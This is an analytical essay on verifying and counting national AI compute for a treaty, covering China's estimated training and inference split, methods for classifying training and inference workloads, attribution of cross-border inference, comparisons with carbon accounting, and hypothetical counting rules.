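In a demand-side analysis that ChinaTalk published under the same title as its count of chips, Nick Corvino roughly estimates how much compute China's AI systems need. He puts the demand from chatbots, business services, recommender systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses at 237,000 H100e running constantly. If the chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs 431,000 H100e for this work. He adds 128,000 for training and research, which he assumes are busy 80 per cent of the time. On these figures, inference accounts for 77 per cent of the chips China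 needs.

But those chips come to only about 558,000, a fifth of his total. He reaches 2.8 million by assuming that 20 per cent of China's chips are operating at any moment, because the rest are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. If that figure already allows for idle time in the chips that are switched on, he has counted idle time twice, and the total should be nearer 1.7 million. Either way, most of the stock has no known use, and if the Chinese government declared those chips as training, inference or spare capacity, the claim would be hard to disprove from public data.

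Corvino's figure for training may also be too low. OpenAI alone had about 900,000 H100e for R&D, seven times his figure for all of China. Chinese developers have far less to spend, but if his method misses many of their failed experiments and abandoned runs, the estimated inference share is too high.

The Institute for Progress offers some support for a high inference share in China. According to ServerNews, it estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI. The United States has only about seven times as much of all the AI compute supplied since 2022. If both figures are right, training takes less than half as large a share of the stock in China as in the United States. If 49 per cent of American chips don't run inference, which is the middle estimate, the Chinese share would be about 22 per cent, close to Corvino's 23. The agreement may be a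 coincidence, since the sources define training differently and cover different dates.

If the difference is real, counting inference would more than double China's contribution relative to that of the United States. China's figure would be a sixteenth of the American one if only training compute were counted, and about a seventh if all chips were. China would then have a strong reason to dispute the rule, or to declare a split between training and inference that suited it.

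## Checking a state's declared split between training and inference

Other states besides China would also have a reason to declare a convenient split. Counting chips would not expose a false declaration, because chips used for inference today can be used for training tomorrow. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, switched one Nvidia H200 repeatedly between inference and training, with bursts of training as short as five seconds. The model had only 168 million parameters, and a large cluster would need longer to load a large model. But developers who generate rollouts and update weights on the same chips have to switch repeatedly during a single run, so the changeover on a large cluster probably takes minutes rather than weeks.

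Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A million H100e running at 40 per cent of peak could perform that much computation in about a week with 8-bit arithmetic, or two weeks with 16-bit. By the middle estimate above, the United States had 5 million H100e running inference at the end of 2025. Moving a million of these to training for one week would reduce the country's inference chip-hours for the year by 0.4 per cent. At the same utilisation, 1,000 H100e would reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a month with 16-bit arithmetic.

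Much of the research on verification is about catching forbidden training runs. A ban on large runs fails if inspectors miss the one week when a run takes place, whereas missing a week barely changes an estimate of a state's annual compute. The results of this research look better, though sometimes worse, when the aim is to measure the share of compute used for training or inference.

### What a large training run needs

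To run a model, chips must hold its weights in memory, which takes one or two bytes per parameter. A common training set-up also stores gradients, the corrections computed in the backward pass, and several running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs up to 200 gigabytes to run and about 1.6 terabytes to train. Twenty H100s have that much memory, so memory alone rules out training at very few sites.

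Networking is a tighter constraint. Usually, groups of chips train copies of the model on different data and combine their gradients after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the 100-billion-parameter model has 200 gigabytes of gradients to share, and a step may take only about a second. That requires very fast links, which inspectors can see.

Distributed training spreads a run over separate sites. It can use slower connections because the sites combine their results less often and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. Reaching a million chips would take 200 such sites, but a state hiding a run could use fewer and train for longer. Inspectors therefore can't assume a medium-sized site is harmless, even if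 it is too small to train a leading model alone.

### Signals that differ between the two uses

Scher and Thiergart, of MIRI, discuss classifying workloads without reading the code, mainly by measuring power draw, traffic between chips, numerical precision and changes to the weights. They think this is likely to be difficult if a state is trying to cheat, but possibly feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

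Power draw differs between training and inference because training runs in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models each training step as a burst of heavy computation followed by a pause while the chips exchange results, when power falls by about 30 per cent. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

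Training also has a detectable effect on a single chip's power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update made training easiest to recognise. They expect memory speed to limit the update, so the arithmetic units do less work and power draw dips briefly.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, make a more basic argument from energy. They point out that training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, and that an operator cannot avoid this without giving up the weight update. Because a meter measures energy rather than tokens, the argument helps only if inspectors can also check how many tokens the chips processed.

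Training usually creates more traffic between chips than inference does, because chips that train together have to combine gradients, while separate copies of a finished model exchange little. On machines with up to eight chips, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of training, including disguised training, which they attribute partly to traffic patterns. However, inference can also need heavy traffic if a large model's weights are spread over many chips, so traffic between groups of chips is more informative than traffic within a group.

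Precision is a weaker signal. Developers often run models with 8-bit numbers and train them with 16-bit ones, because coarse rounding can wipe out small changes to the weights, but they can also do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart list precision as a possible signal, but none of the four classification experiments described below tests it alone. Precision also makes power readings harder to interpret. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a 32-bit operation on an Nvidia A100 took 13.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

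The most direct evidence of training would be a change in the weights. A secure processor beside the chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes the broader framework as at an early design stage. A power probe cannot replace this check, because Kimpson's monitor reacted the same way whether a run applied its updates or computed them all and discarded them.

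### Classification experiments in 2026

Four studies from 2026 tested how well such signals work. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around one chip's power cables. Both trained a random forest, a program that combines the answers of hundreds of simple decision trees, on labelled examples.

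Kimpson also used a current probe, but with a different method that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. He first recorded the operator's declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of training, but an alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a weather simulation rather than training.

| Study | Measurement | Test | Main result |
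|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work flagged as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of undisguised training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms |
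| Kimpson | Current into one chip | 23.4 hours on one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes detected; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These error rates would cause serious trouble for a ban. If a million chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would have about 114,000 alarms an hour to investigate. (Most of Kimpson's 8.8 hours were idle time, so the rate on busy chips is even less certain.)

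For a national account, small errors matter much less, because inspectors can subtract them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training. If t is the true share of training, the share it would report is

0.989t + 0.031(1 − t).

If the true share were 49 per cent, the reported share would be 50 per cent. If the true share were 5 per cent, the reported share would be 7.9 per cent. That is a large relative error, but anyone who knew the two error rates could solve the equation for t and recover the true share.

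That correction works only if the error rates are the same in real data centres as in the tests. Rahman and Tajdari's results are somewhat encouraging, since their classifier, after learning from eight types of chip, was over 99 per cent accurate on types it had not seen. But no real measurement in these studies covers more than eight chips working together, and the evidence for whole sites is entirely simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of their simulation on published power measurements, but they had to construct the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against a real site.

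### Deliberate disguise

An operator can try to disguise training as inference by changing how it runs. Across the studies, classifiers do much worse against disguises they were not trained on. On the hardest unfamiliar cases, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent once the classifier was trained on examples of them, but inspectors would not have examples of a method that a state had invented in secret.

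Disguising training also slows it down, by 28 to 69 per cent with the methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried. In the simulated data centres, the most effective disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs. In a small real experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 per cent more compute. Scher and Thiergart expect a state to accept some slowdown if it badly wants to break a ban. A state that only wants a lower fee has much less reason to waste half its training compute, though the saving would depend on the counting rule.

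An operator can hide training more easily by falsifying the evidence. Rahman and Tajdari's result holds only if the operator cannot alter the chips' readings, which they say requires tamper-resistant hardware, signed data and protected monitoring software. An outside probe avoids that problem, but if an operator secretly trains while inspectors record the declared work, Kimpson's monitor can later miss training without giving any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

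### Why reinforcement learning blurs the signals

Even a classifier that perfectly identified what chips were doing would give the wrong split, because a national account depends partly on why they were doing it. For example, the rollouts a model generates during reinforcement learning count as development compute, but a probe on the chip would record them as ordinary text generation.

Counting rollouts as inference could cause a large error, since generating them can take more than half of the compute in reinforcement learning. A developer can also run the rollouts on one group of chips and the weight updates on another. Inspectors would then find what looks like a training cluster and a separate chatbot service, connected only by the files passing between them.

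Kimpson and colleagues look for training by searching for a cycle that repeats between about 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. This cycle changes if the same chips do both training and inference. Reinforcement learning, for example, may spend minutes generating text between short periods of training, so a five-minute recording might contain little of the cycle. Synthetic data is often generated by inference in large batches, which Kimpson and colleagues point out can also produce a regular cycle and trigger a false alarm.

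Nobody has measured how much this matters. Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples are all forms of fine-tuning, as are Kimpson's. The closest tests are Rahman and Tajdari's runs that mixed weight updates with inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads recognised 52 to 60 per cent of these runs, and one trained on other disguised runs recognised 87 to 100 per cent. This suggests that a classifier could detect reinforcement learning if it were trained on the right examples. Inspectors would still have to decide how much of the surrounding inference belonged to the training.

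*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that classification depends on training and inference having distinct signatures, which they may lose as the two converge. Testing classification on reinforcement learning at a real developer would now be more useful than improving its accuracy on fine-tuning by another percentage point.

### Logs and sampled re-computation

The obvious way to learn what chips were used for is to make the operator keep records. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre logs its jobs and inspectors choose some to be rerun in a data centre both sides trust. If the results match, the declared job was real. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left over after the confirmed jobs are too few for a violation.

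Sampling reduces the amount of checking. If a state falsely labels 0.4 per cent of its chip-hours, about the share calculated above for one week of training on a million H100e, a random sample of 750 chip-hours has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. Inspectors could use the same sample to estimate the share of chip-hours spent on training to within about four percentage points. They can also use logs to identify rollouts, by checking whether a job's outputs appear in the data for a later training run.

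Most of the difficulties come from a lack of trust. Re-running a job requires the code, the weights and the input, and for inference the input may be a customer's private conversation. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and in some of the futures they consider, a government would guard its models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

A log can also mislead by overstating how many chips a real job needed. An operator might declare 1,000 chips for a job that needed 700, and train on the other 300. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists this as an open problem, since inspectors need to know how efficiently a job could have run. It suggests comparing the total declared work with the amount that power meter readings imply.

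Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work such a comparison would miss. Let h be the fraction of a machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a fraction of that same capacity, can be as large as the smaller of

sh + b and γ(1 − h).

The first expression is the limit set by energy. In it, s reflects uncertainty about how much energy a declared operation uses compared with the most efficient hidden one, and b reflects uncertainty about the machine's idle power. The second expression is the limit set by spare time, where γ is how much faster the hidden work can run in a lower-precision number format.

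On the A100, their measurements give s ≈ 2.14, b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16. So the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most the machine could have done in the declared format. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent.

The most demanding set of extra checks, which includes re-running the declared work under known conditions, lowers the limit to 5.9 per cent of capacity. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, that would still be up to 15 per cent of the declared computation. Power meters are therefore useful alongside logs but are a poor replacement for them.

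### Limits on the links between chips

Another option is to slow the links between chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, so that inspectors have less to classify. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into small pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. Engineers could do this with existing network equipment, and inspectors could check it with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

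Rough figures show why limiting a pod's external bandwidth might work. Suppose each chip in a pod serves 50 coding agents, and each agent writes 35 tokens a second and reads 25 tokens for every one it writes. At four bytes a token, the pod needs about 23 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending 200 gigabytes of gradients would take 2.4 hours, for a training step that normally takes about a second.

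Distributed training reduces this margin. If the pods combined their results only every 500 steps and compressed them to a quarter of the size, each exchange would take 36 minutes for about eight minutes of computation, so training would run at roughly a quarter of its normal speed. Another fourfold compression would remove nearly all of the delay. These figures are invented, and such heavy compression might produce a worse model, but a limit that looks safe today could fail after a few improvements in training methods.

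The limits also hinder honest users. Video and images need much more bandwidth than text, so a pod built for chatbots might be useless for video or images. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this, along with the risk that developers' practices will change.

A further problem for a national account is that a pod can train by itself. At 40 per cent of peak with 16-bit arithmetic, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days, and its post-training limit of 10^23 in about three weeks. A pod can also generate rollouts, which are sent out as text that a slow link can carry. Slow links are good evidence that a pod is not part of a very large pre-training run, but they do not prove that it is doing inference for customers.

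### Chips built for inference

If some chips could run models but not train them, a state could declare them by type and inspectors would only need to count them. Several companies sell chips for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia and Groq's processors. A designer can make such a chip cheaper or faster by leaving out things that training needs, such as fast links to many other chips, memory for gradients, or good support for higher-precision arithmetic.

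A chip marketed for inference may still be able to train models. Google presented its Ironwood chip in 2025 as designed for inference, but customers can also train on it. Scher and Thiergart say that some existing inference chips are not limited enough to exclude from monitoring. They would like designers to start work early on chips that are very inefficient at training.

At present, sorting chips by type would separate only a small part of most countries' stocks, because Nvidia's general-purpose chips dominate. A treaty could encourage states to buy inference-only chips by inspecting those chips less often, but they would take years to replace the chips already installed. Even then, inference-only chips can produce rollouts and synthetic data for training, so a chip's type would show that it ran inference but not whether the work should be counted under training or inference.

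### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart rate checking chips against their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could also record how the chips are connected and ask cloud companies who rents them. Invoices would help separate external from internal inference.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers consider the layers that rely on people closest to ready, although their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. The researchers expect that states could get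 around the technical layers until much more research is done.

Human sources may be more useful for checking a national account of AI compute than for checking a ban. A state could conceal one short training run with a small, loyal team, but to mislabel a tenth of its AI compute for a year, it would need the cooperation of many engineers, accountants and cloud customers, any of whom might reveal it.

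Measurements cannot yet reliably distinguish training from inference. Researchers would have to test classifiers on thousands of chips and on reinforcement learning, chip makers would have to protect the readings from tampering, and states would have to agree on a place to re-run sensitive jobs. None of this looks impossible, but a treaty signed soon could not depend on such measurements.

### How much error a treaty would have to tolerate

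Rollouts would probably cause more error than the classifiers. In the middle estimate for the United States, research and development at the five leading developers uses 33 per cent of the country's chips. If rollouts used 29 per cent of those research and development chips, the illustrative share given earlier for Grok 4's compute, a classification based on physical signals would wrongly count about ten percentage points of the national total as inference.

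Until inspectors can check logs, a treaty should therefore allow for errors of around ten percentage points in a declared split, even from states that are not trying to cheat. Logs and random sampling might reduce the error to four or five points. The same error matters more for states where a smaller share of chips does work other than inference. Ten points is about a fifth of the estimated 49 per cent of American chips that do not run inference, but nearly half of the 22 per cent estimated for China.

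Ten per cent of the American stock is about 970,000 H100e. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit performance, those chips could complete 24 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. An error of this size would be acceptable for dividing up a treaty's costs, but it would make the split useless for enforcing a limit on training. Such a limit would need its own inspections.

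## Assigning cross-border inference to a state

Even if inspectors knew exactly how much inference a data centre ran, they would still have to decide which state to attribute it to. The chips may be in one country, belong to a company from another, run a model developed in a third and serve users in a fourth.

The same problem is smaller for training. A training run happens once, at one site or a few, and produces a model for one developer, so usually only the host state and the developer's state are involved. Once the model is finished, the developer can copy it to data centres in many countries and serve users in many others. The chips that run it don't need to be close together. Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that China's scattered and poorly connected clusters are a handicap for training leading models but can still run them.

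Companies also have a lot of freedom over where to run inference. Omaar argues in *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* that it has to happen close to users to reduce delays and costs and keep the service reliable, and cites Microsoft's data centres in Kenya. But distance adds little to the wait for a long answer. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a model writing 35 tokens a second needs 29 seconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Voice assistants are more sensitive to delay, and some governments want their data kept in the country. Much other inference could run almost anywhere, including in states where a treaty would count it least.

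### One data centre, four possible answers

Suppose a data centre in state C holds 100,000 H100e. A company from state A owns the chips and runs its own model on them, and all its customers are in state D. An account could assign this inference to the state where the chips are located (the host basis), where their owner is based, where the model's developer is based, or where people use the outputs. None of the treaty drafts discussed earlier contains a rule for assigning it, so the four bases have no official standing. The table shows which state the inference would be assigned to if the arrangement changed.

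| Arrangement | Host | Owner | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's company owns the chips and serves customers in D | C | A | A | D |
| A's company sells the chips to a company in B and rents them back | C | B | A | D |
| A company in B licenses the model and runs it on its own chips in C | C | B | A | D |
| A's company uses its own chips for its research agents | C | A | A | A |

The middle two rows are identical because neither the owner basis nor the developer basis reflects who controls the chips. A's company decides what the chips do when it rents them back, but it has no say over them when B's company licenses the model.

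### Host and owner

The host basis assigns inference to the state with physical control of the chips. C can cut the site's electricity or seize the hardware, regardless of its contract with A's company. Seizing the chips would not necessarily give C the model, and C would need engineers and working software to use the chips. If it had both, 100,000 H100e running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

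A system's location can still overstate a state's control over it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites studies in which real autonomy also depends on ownership and supply chains. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates control with the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions, and act on them within local limits. By that standard, a host state that can only shut a system down has very little control, although a shutdown is what a treaty would need from it in an emergency.

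The host basis also needs the simplest data, because inspectors can count chips in buildings they can visit. State A could reduce its figure by encouraging its companies to build abroad, perhaps in a state outside the treaty. If the account measures computation, the figure could fall almost at once, because a company can reroute requests to another country. A reduction would take longer if the account measures chips, since the company has to move hardware or build a new site and find electricity for it.

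The owner basis needs sales records and company registers, which are easier to manipulate. A's company could transfer the chips to a subsidiary in B without moving them. A treaty could stop this by tracing each subsidiary to its ultimate parent, but ownership would still not reliably show who directs the work. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. Both companies are American, so the deal does not change any state's total. If the tenant were foreign, the owner basis would assign the work to the United States even though a foreign company directed it.

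### The developer, and models sold through another company's cloud

The developer basis assigns inference according to control over the model. A's company decides how to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and if it runs the service itself, it can also watch for misuse, suspend customers or withdraw the model. That makes A the right state to approach about safeguards. An account on this basis would need the company's records of how much computation it runs at each site, plus records from anyone else who runs the model.

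Those other companies complicate even estimates for single developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and run them in their own data centres. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether this compute belongs to the developer. The developer earns money from it but may lack operational control, and so may be unable to switch the chips to research. Whether this compute is counted changes the estimates by around 10 to 25 per cent.

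Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from selling its models. This share is said to be about half of Anthropic's gross margin on those sales. If the margin is 40 to 80 per cent, the cloud companies receive 20 to 40 per cent of the sales, which suggests total sales through them of roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, the models sold through cloud companies used only about 10 per cent of its total compute, or roughly 120,000 H100e. For OpenAI, a high estimate is 25 per cent of its own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e.

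Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it treats similar arrangements differently. It includes the compute in Anthropic's case because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It excludes the compute for Microsoft's sales because, before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only 20 per cent of the revenue from those sales. OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026. Following the accounts is a reasonable way to estimate a company's resources, but a treaty could not use this method, because two companies could change which state the compute was assigned to by rewriting a contract.

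In these cases the developers and the cloud companies are all American, so the American total is the same on an owner or a developer basis. The choice would matter if B's company ran A's model. Counting the compute toward A would be fair because A's company built in the model's safeguards, but unfair because it cannot redirect the chips. If anyone could download the model, A's company would not even know how much people used it. A state might also avoid having compute counted toward it by having a local company slightly fine-tune a foreign model, or a foreign company a local one, and calling the result a new model. The account would therefore need a cut-off for when a fine-tuned model counts as new, like the European Union's one-third test.

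### The user

The user basis assigns inference to the state whose users benefit from it. D's customers receive the answers, and their demand helps to pay for the data centre. When a developer in A runs research agents, it is its own customer, so that inference is assigned to A even when the chips are in C.

Some of the necessary data exists, since AI companies know where they send their bills. But a firm in D may build an app on the model and sell it to people in E, and individuals can disguise their location. A state could also ask its large companies to buy AI services through foreign subsidiaries. Checking any of this would require customer records from a company that answers to another government.

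D also has little power over the risk. It can ban a service at home, but it cannot switch off the chips or train a model on them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* cites a census of public cloud chips that divides countries into a "Compute North", equipped to develop AI, a "Compute South", equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The user basis would assign inference compute to states in the desert, even though they have no meaningful hardware to inspect.

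### Data centres built for foreign companies

The largest current example is in Abu Dhabi. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the planned UAE-US AI Campus would hold up to 5 GW of data centres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The rest of the campus is still only planned. If all the power went to GB200 chips, 200 MW would support about 240,000 H100e and the full gigawatt about 1.2 million, roughly as much as China's legal stock at the end of 2025.

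The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42, an Emirati company, pays for the project and that OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) adds that G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the site and that G42 was in talks with Google, Microsoft and others about joining the wider campus. The UAE hopes to serve customers in Africa and India as well as at home.

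The host basis would assign the inference to the UAE, and the owner basis probably would too, if G42 owns the chips it is paying for. The developer basis would assign the United States the inference of any OpenAI model that runs there, and the user basis would divide the inference among the customers' countries. An account could therefore defensibly assign more than a million H100e to either the UAE or the United States.

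Control is divided too. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, and state-backed bodies plan much of the country's electricity supply, so the government could shut the site down. American companies run the site day to day, and it gets its chips under an agreement with the United States that allows up to 500,000 a year. The United States could therefore stop the site from growing, but it could not easily remove chips already installed.

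War may change what the campus can be used for. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and The National cites a Reuters report that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites. That would make it less suitable for large training runs but still usable for inference, and inspectors would have more places to visit.

Inference at Saudi Arabia's planned data centres would be simpler to assign. Humain, a state-owned company, is working with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon on data centres that would total 1.9 GW by 2030. Its aims include developing Arabic-language models and supporting Saudi start-ups. If Humain owns the chips and uses them for those purposes, the inference would be assigned mainly to Saudi Arabia under all four bases.

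### What carbon accounts did to national totals

Climate statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A territorial account, often called production-based, charges a country for the emissions within its borders. A consumption-based account adjusts them for trade:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

Applied to inference, the same formula gives C 100,000 − 100,000 + 0 = 0 H100e and D the full 100,000 H100e.

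Britain publishes three totals for its greenhouse gas emissions, which correspond closely to the host, owner and user bases. Its statistics office, the ONS, puts territorial emissions for 2023 at 384 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. British residents and British-registered businesses emitted 480 million tonnes, including their emissions abroad. The footprint of everything Britain consumed was 699 million tonnes, 82 per cent above the territorial figure. The choice of total also affects how much progress Britain seems to have made, because territorial emissions had fallen by about 52 per cent since 1990 and the footprint by only 24 per cent.

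The developer basis has no equivalent in these accounts. An equivalent would assign a power station's emissions to the country whose engineers designed it.

The gaps are smaller for the largest emitters. The table gives 2022 carbon dioxide figures from The Human Quest, an unsigned website that draws on the Global Carbon Budget.

| Emitter | Territorial (billion tonnes) | Consumption (billion tonnes) | Change |
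|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11.4 | 10.7 | −6% |
| United States | 5.0 | 5.8 | +16% |
| European Union | 2.8 | 3.5 | +25% |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | −11% |

The American figure may be too high, since Pomerleau, in *Emissions embedded in global trade*, puts net imports at only about 7 per cent of production emissions in 2019. Places that specialise can have much larger gaps. Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region that supplies energy to others, emitted 578 million tonnes in 2012, about twice its consumption-based total, according to *Chinese CO2 emission flows have reversed since the global financial crisis*. Beijing emitted about half its consumption-based total. A small state with a huge data centre serving foreigners would have a gap like Inner Mongolia's or larger, because nearly all of the centre's output could go abroad.

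Governments nevertheless kept the territorial basis for official purposes. Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* notes that countries use it to report emissions and set targets. No country has to report the consumption figure, according to *UK and England's Carbon Footprint Summary of Methods 2026* (2026), a paper from Defra, Britain's environment department. One likely reason is that consumption accounts need detailed trade statistics, and Britain publishes its footprint three years late. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate a three-year-old account of AI compute would be too low by a factor of 27.

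Territorial accounting lets countries reduce their totals by importing more. *Quantitative Estimation of the Climatic Effects of Carbon Transferred by International Trade* estimates that these carbon transfers may have reduced the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only developed countries' emissions, by up to 5.3 per cent. That loss is modest, but rerouting a chatbot request to another country is much easier than moving a steelworks there.

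According to Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026), emissions from international flights and shipping appear in no country's total because governments have never agreed how to divide them. Without a common rule, cross-border inference could also be left out, or it could be counted twice. If C reported on a user basis and D on a host basis, neither would declare the 100,000 H100e. If they swapped methods, both would declare it.

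### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A consumption account makes sense for carbon because a tonne already emitted cannot be put to another use. It causes the same warming whoever bought the goods, and a factory that closes stops adding to the total. But C could still train a model on its chips after they had spent a year answering D's questions or standing idle. A user basis would record C as adding no risk even though it held enough hardware for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

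The effect of demand is also less direct. If D's customers cancelled their subscriptions, A's company would probably sell the capacity to someone else or use it for research. The risk from a unit of inference depends on the model and its safeguards, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

These differences favour assigning duties that concern chips, such as declaring them, admitting inspectors and paying for inspections, to the host state. Only the host can give inspectors access to the building, and its chips are the easiest to check. Duties that concern the model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or monitoring customers, fit the developer's state better, or the operator's state when another company runs the model. The case for assigning compute to the users' states is weakest, since users have the least control and the data is the hardest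 to verify.

If a treaty requires one figure per state, it could divide each chip between host and developer, for example by assigning 50,000 H100e each to C and A. The shares must add up to one so that the world total matches the number of chips. But C could still seize the whole stock, and a half share would show only half of it. This is a reason to count all of it toward the host and record the developer separately.

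That second record would show whether states were moving their burden abroad. ESCoE's *The UK's hidden carbon footprint* describes Britain's consumption account as a similar check, since it shows whether emissions have fallen or only moved to other countries. If the number of chips hosted in A fell while the number running models from A's companies rose, the treaty body would know that A's lower figure came from building elsewhere.

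## Choosing a counting rule

A counting rule turns a state's compute into the figure that determines its share of a treaty's duties. This section compares five rules, all on the host basis, which counts chips in the country where they are located. All five are hypothetical, because no published treaty draft uses any of them to divide duties between states. Two closely resemble published measures, since existing laws and drafts limit development compute and some drafts require states to declare their hardware regardless of its use. The other three resemble researchers' proposals for individual models.

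In the formulas, D is the number of chips a state uses for development, averaged over the year, and I is the number it uses for inference. All figures are in H100e.

| Rule | A state's figure | What inspectors need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Development only | D | Which chips developers use to make models |
| Whole stock | All chips, including idle ones | How many chips the country has |
| Weighted inference | D + wI, with w between 0 and 1 | How the chips divide between D and I |
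| Internal inference | D + the part of I that developers use for their own work | The division, and who receives the outputs |
| Capable models | D + the part of I that runs models above a set capability level | The division, and which model each chip runs |

A state's share is its figure divided by the sum of all states' figures. The weighted rule is the same as the development-only rule at w = 0 and, if no chips are idle, the same as the whole-stock rule at w = 1.

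### Three invented states

Suppose the world has three states. A is a large developer with many customers, and has 5 million H100e in development and 5 million in inference. B trains models but sells little, with 1.6 million in development and 0.4 million in inference. C mostly hosts data centres for foreign companies, with 0.1 million in development and 1.9 million in inference.

For the last two rules, we also assume that developers use 0.5 million of A's inference chips, 0.1 million of B's and none of C's for their own work. We assume that models above the capability level run on 2.5 million of A's inference chips, 0.1 million of B's and 1 million of C's.

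| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 75.3% | 23.3% | 1.4% |
| Development only | 74.6% | 23.9% | 1.5% |
| Weighted inference, w = 0.3 | 73.1% | 19.3% | 7.5% |
| Capable models | 72.8% | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Whole stock | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

If the states split a $100 million budget according to these shares, A would pay between $71 million and $75 million under every rule. C would pay $1.5 million if only development counted and $14.3 million if the whole stock did. B and C have equal stocks, but B would pay 16 times as much as C under the development-only rule.

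### Development, with or without internal inference

The best argument for counting only development is that nobody can run a dangerous model until somebody has trained it. The rule also fits existing laws and treaty drafts, which set their thresholds on training compute.

Inspectors would need to identify all the chips that developers use for training runs, experiments and rollouts. They would also have to decide whether to count safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving out work that developers do only to reduce risks to society. That would remove a reason to do less safety work, but it is hard to tell which work has only that purpose. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety work that also makes AI more capable, which can happen even if an auditor knows exactly how much compute the work used.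 If states reported safety research separately, other states could at least see how much compute each had claimed for it.

State C shows the typical failure. It is counted as contributing 1.5 per cent of the world's risk, but its inference chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight days.

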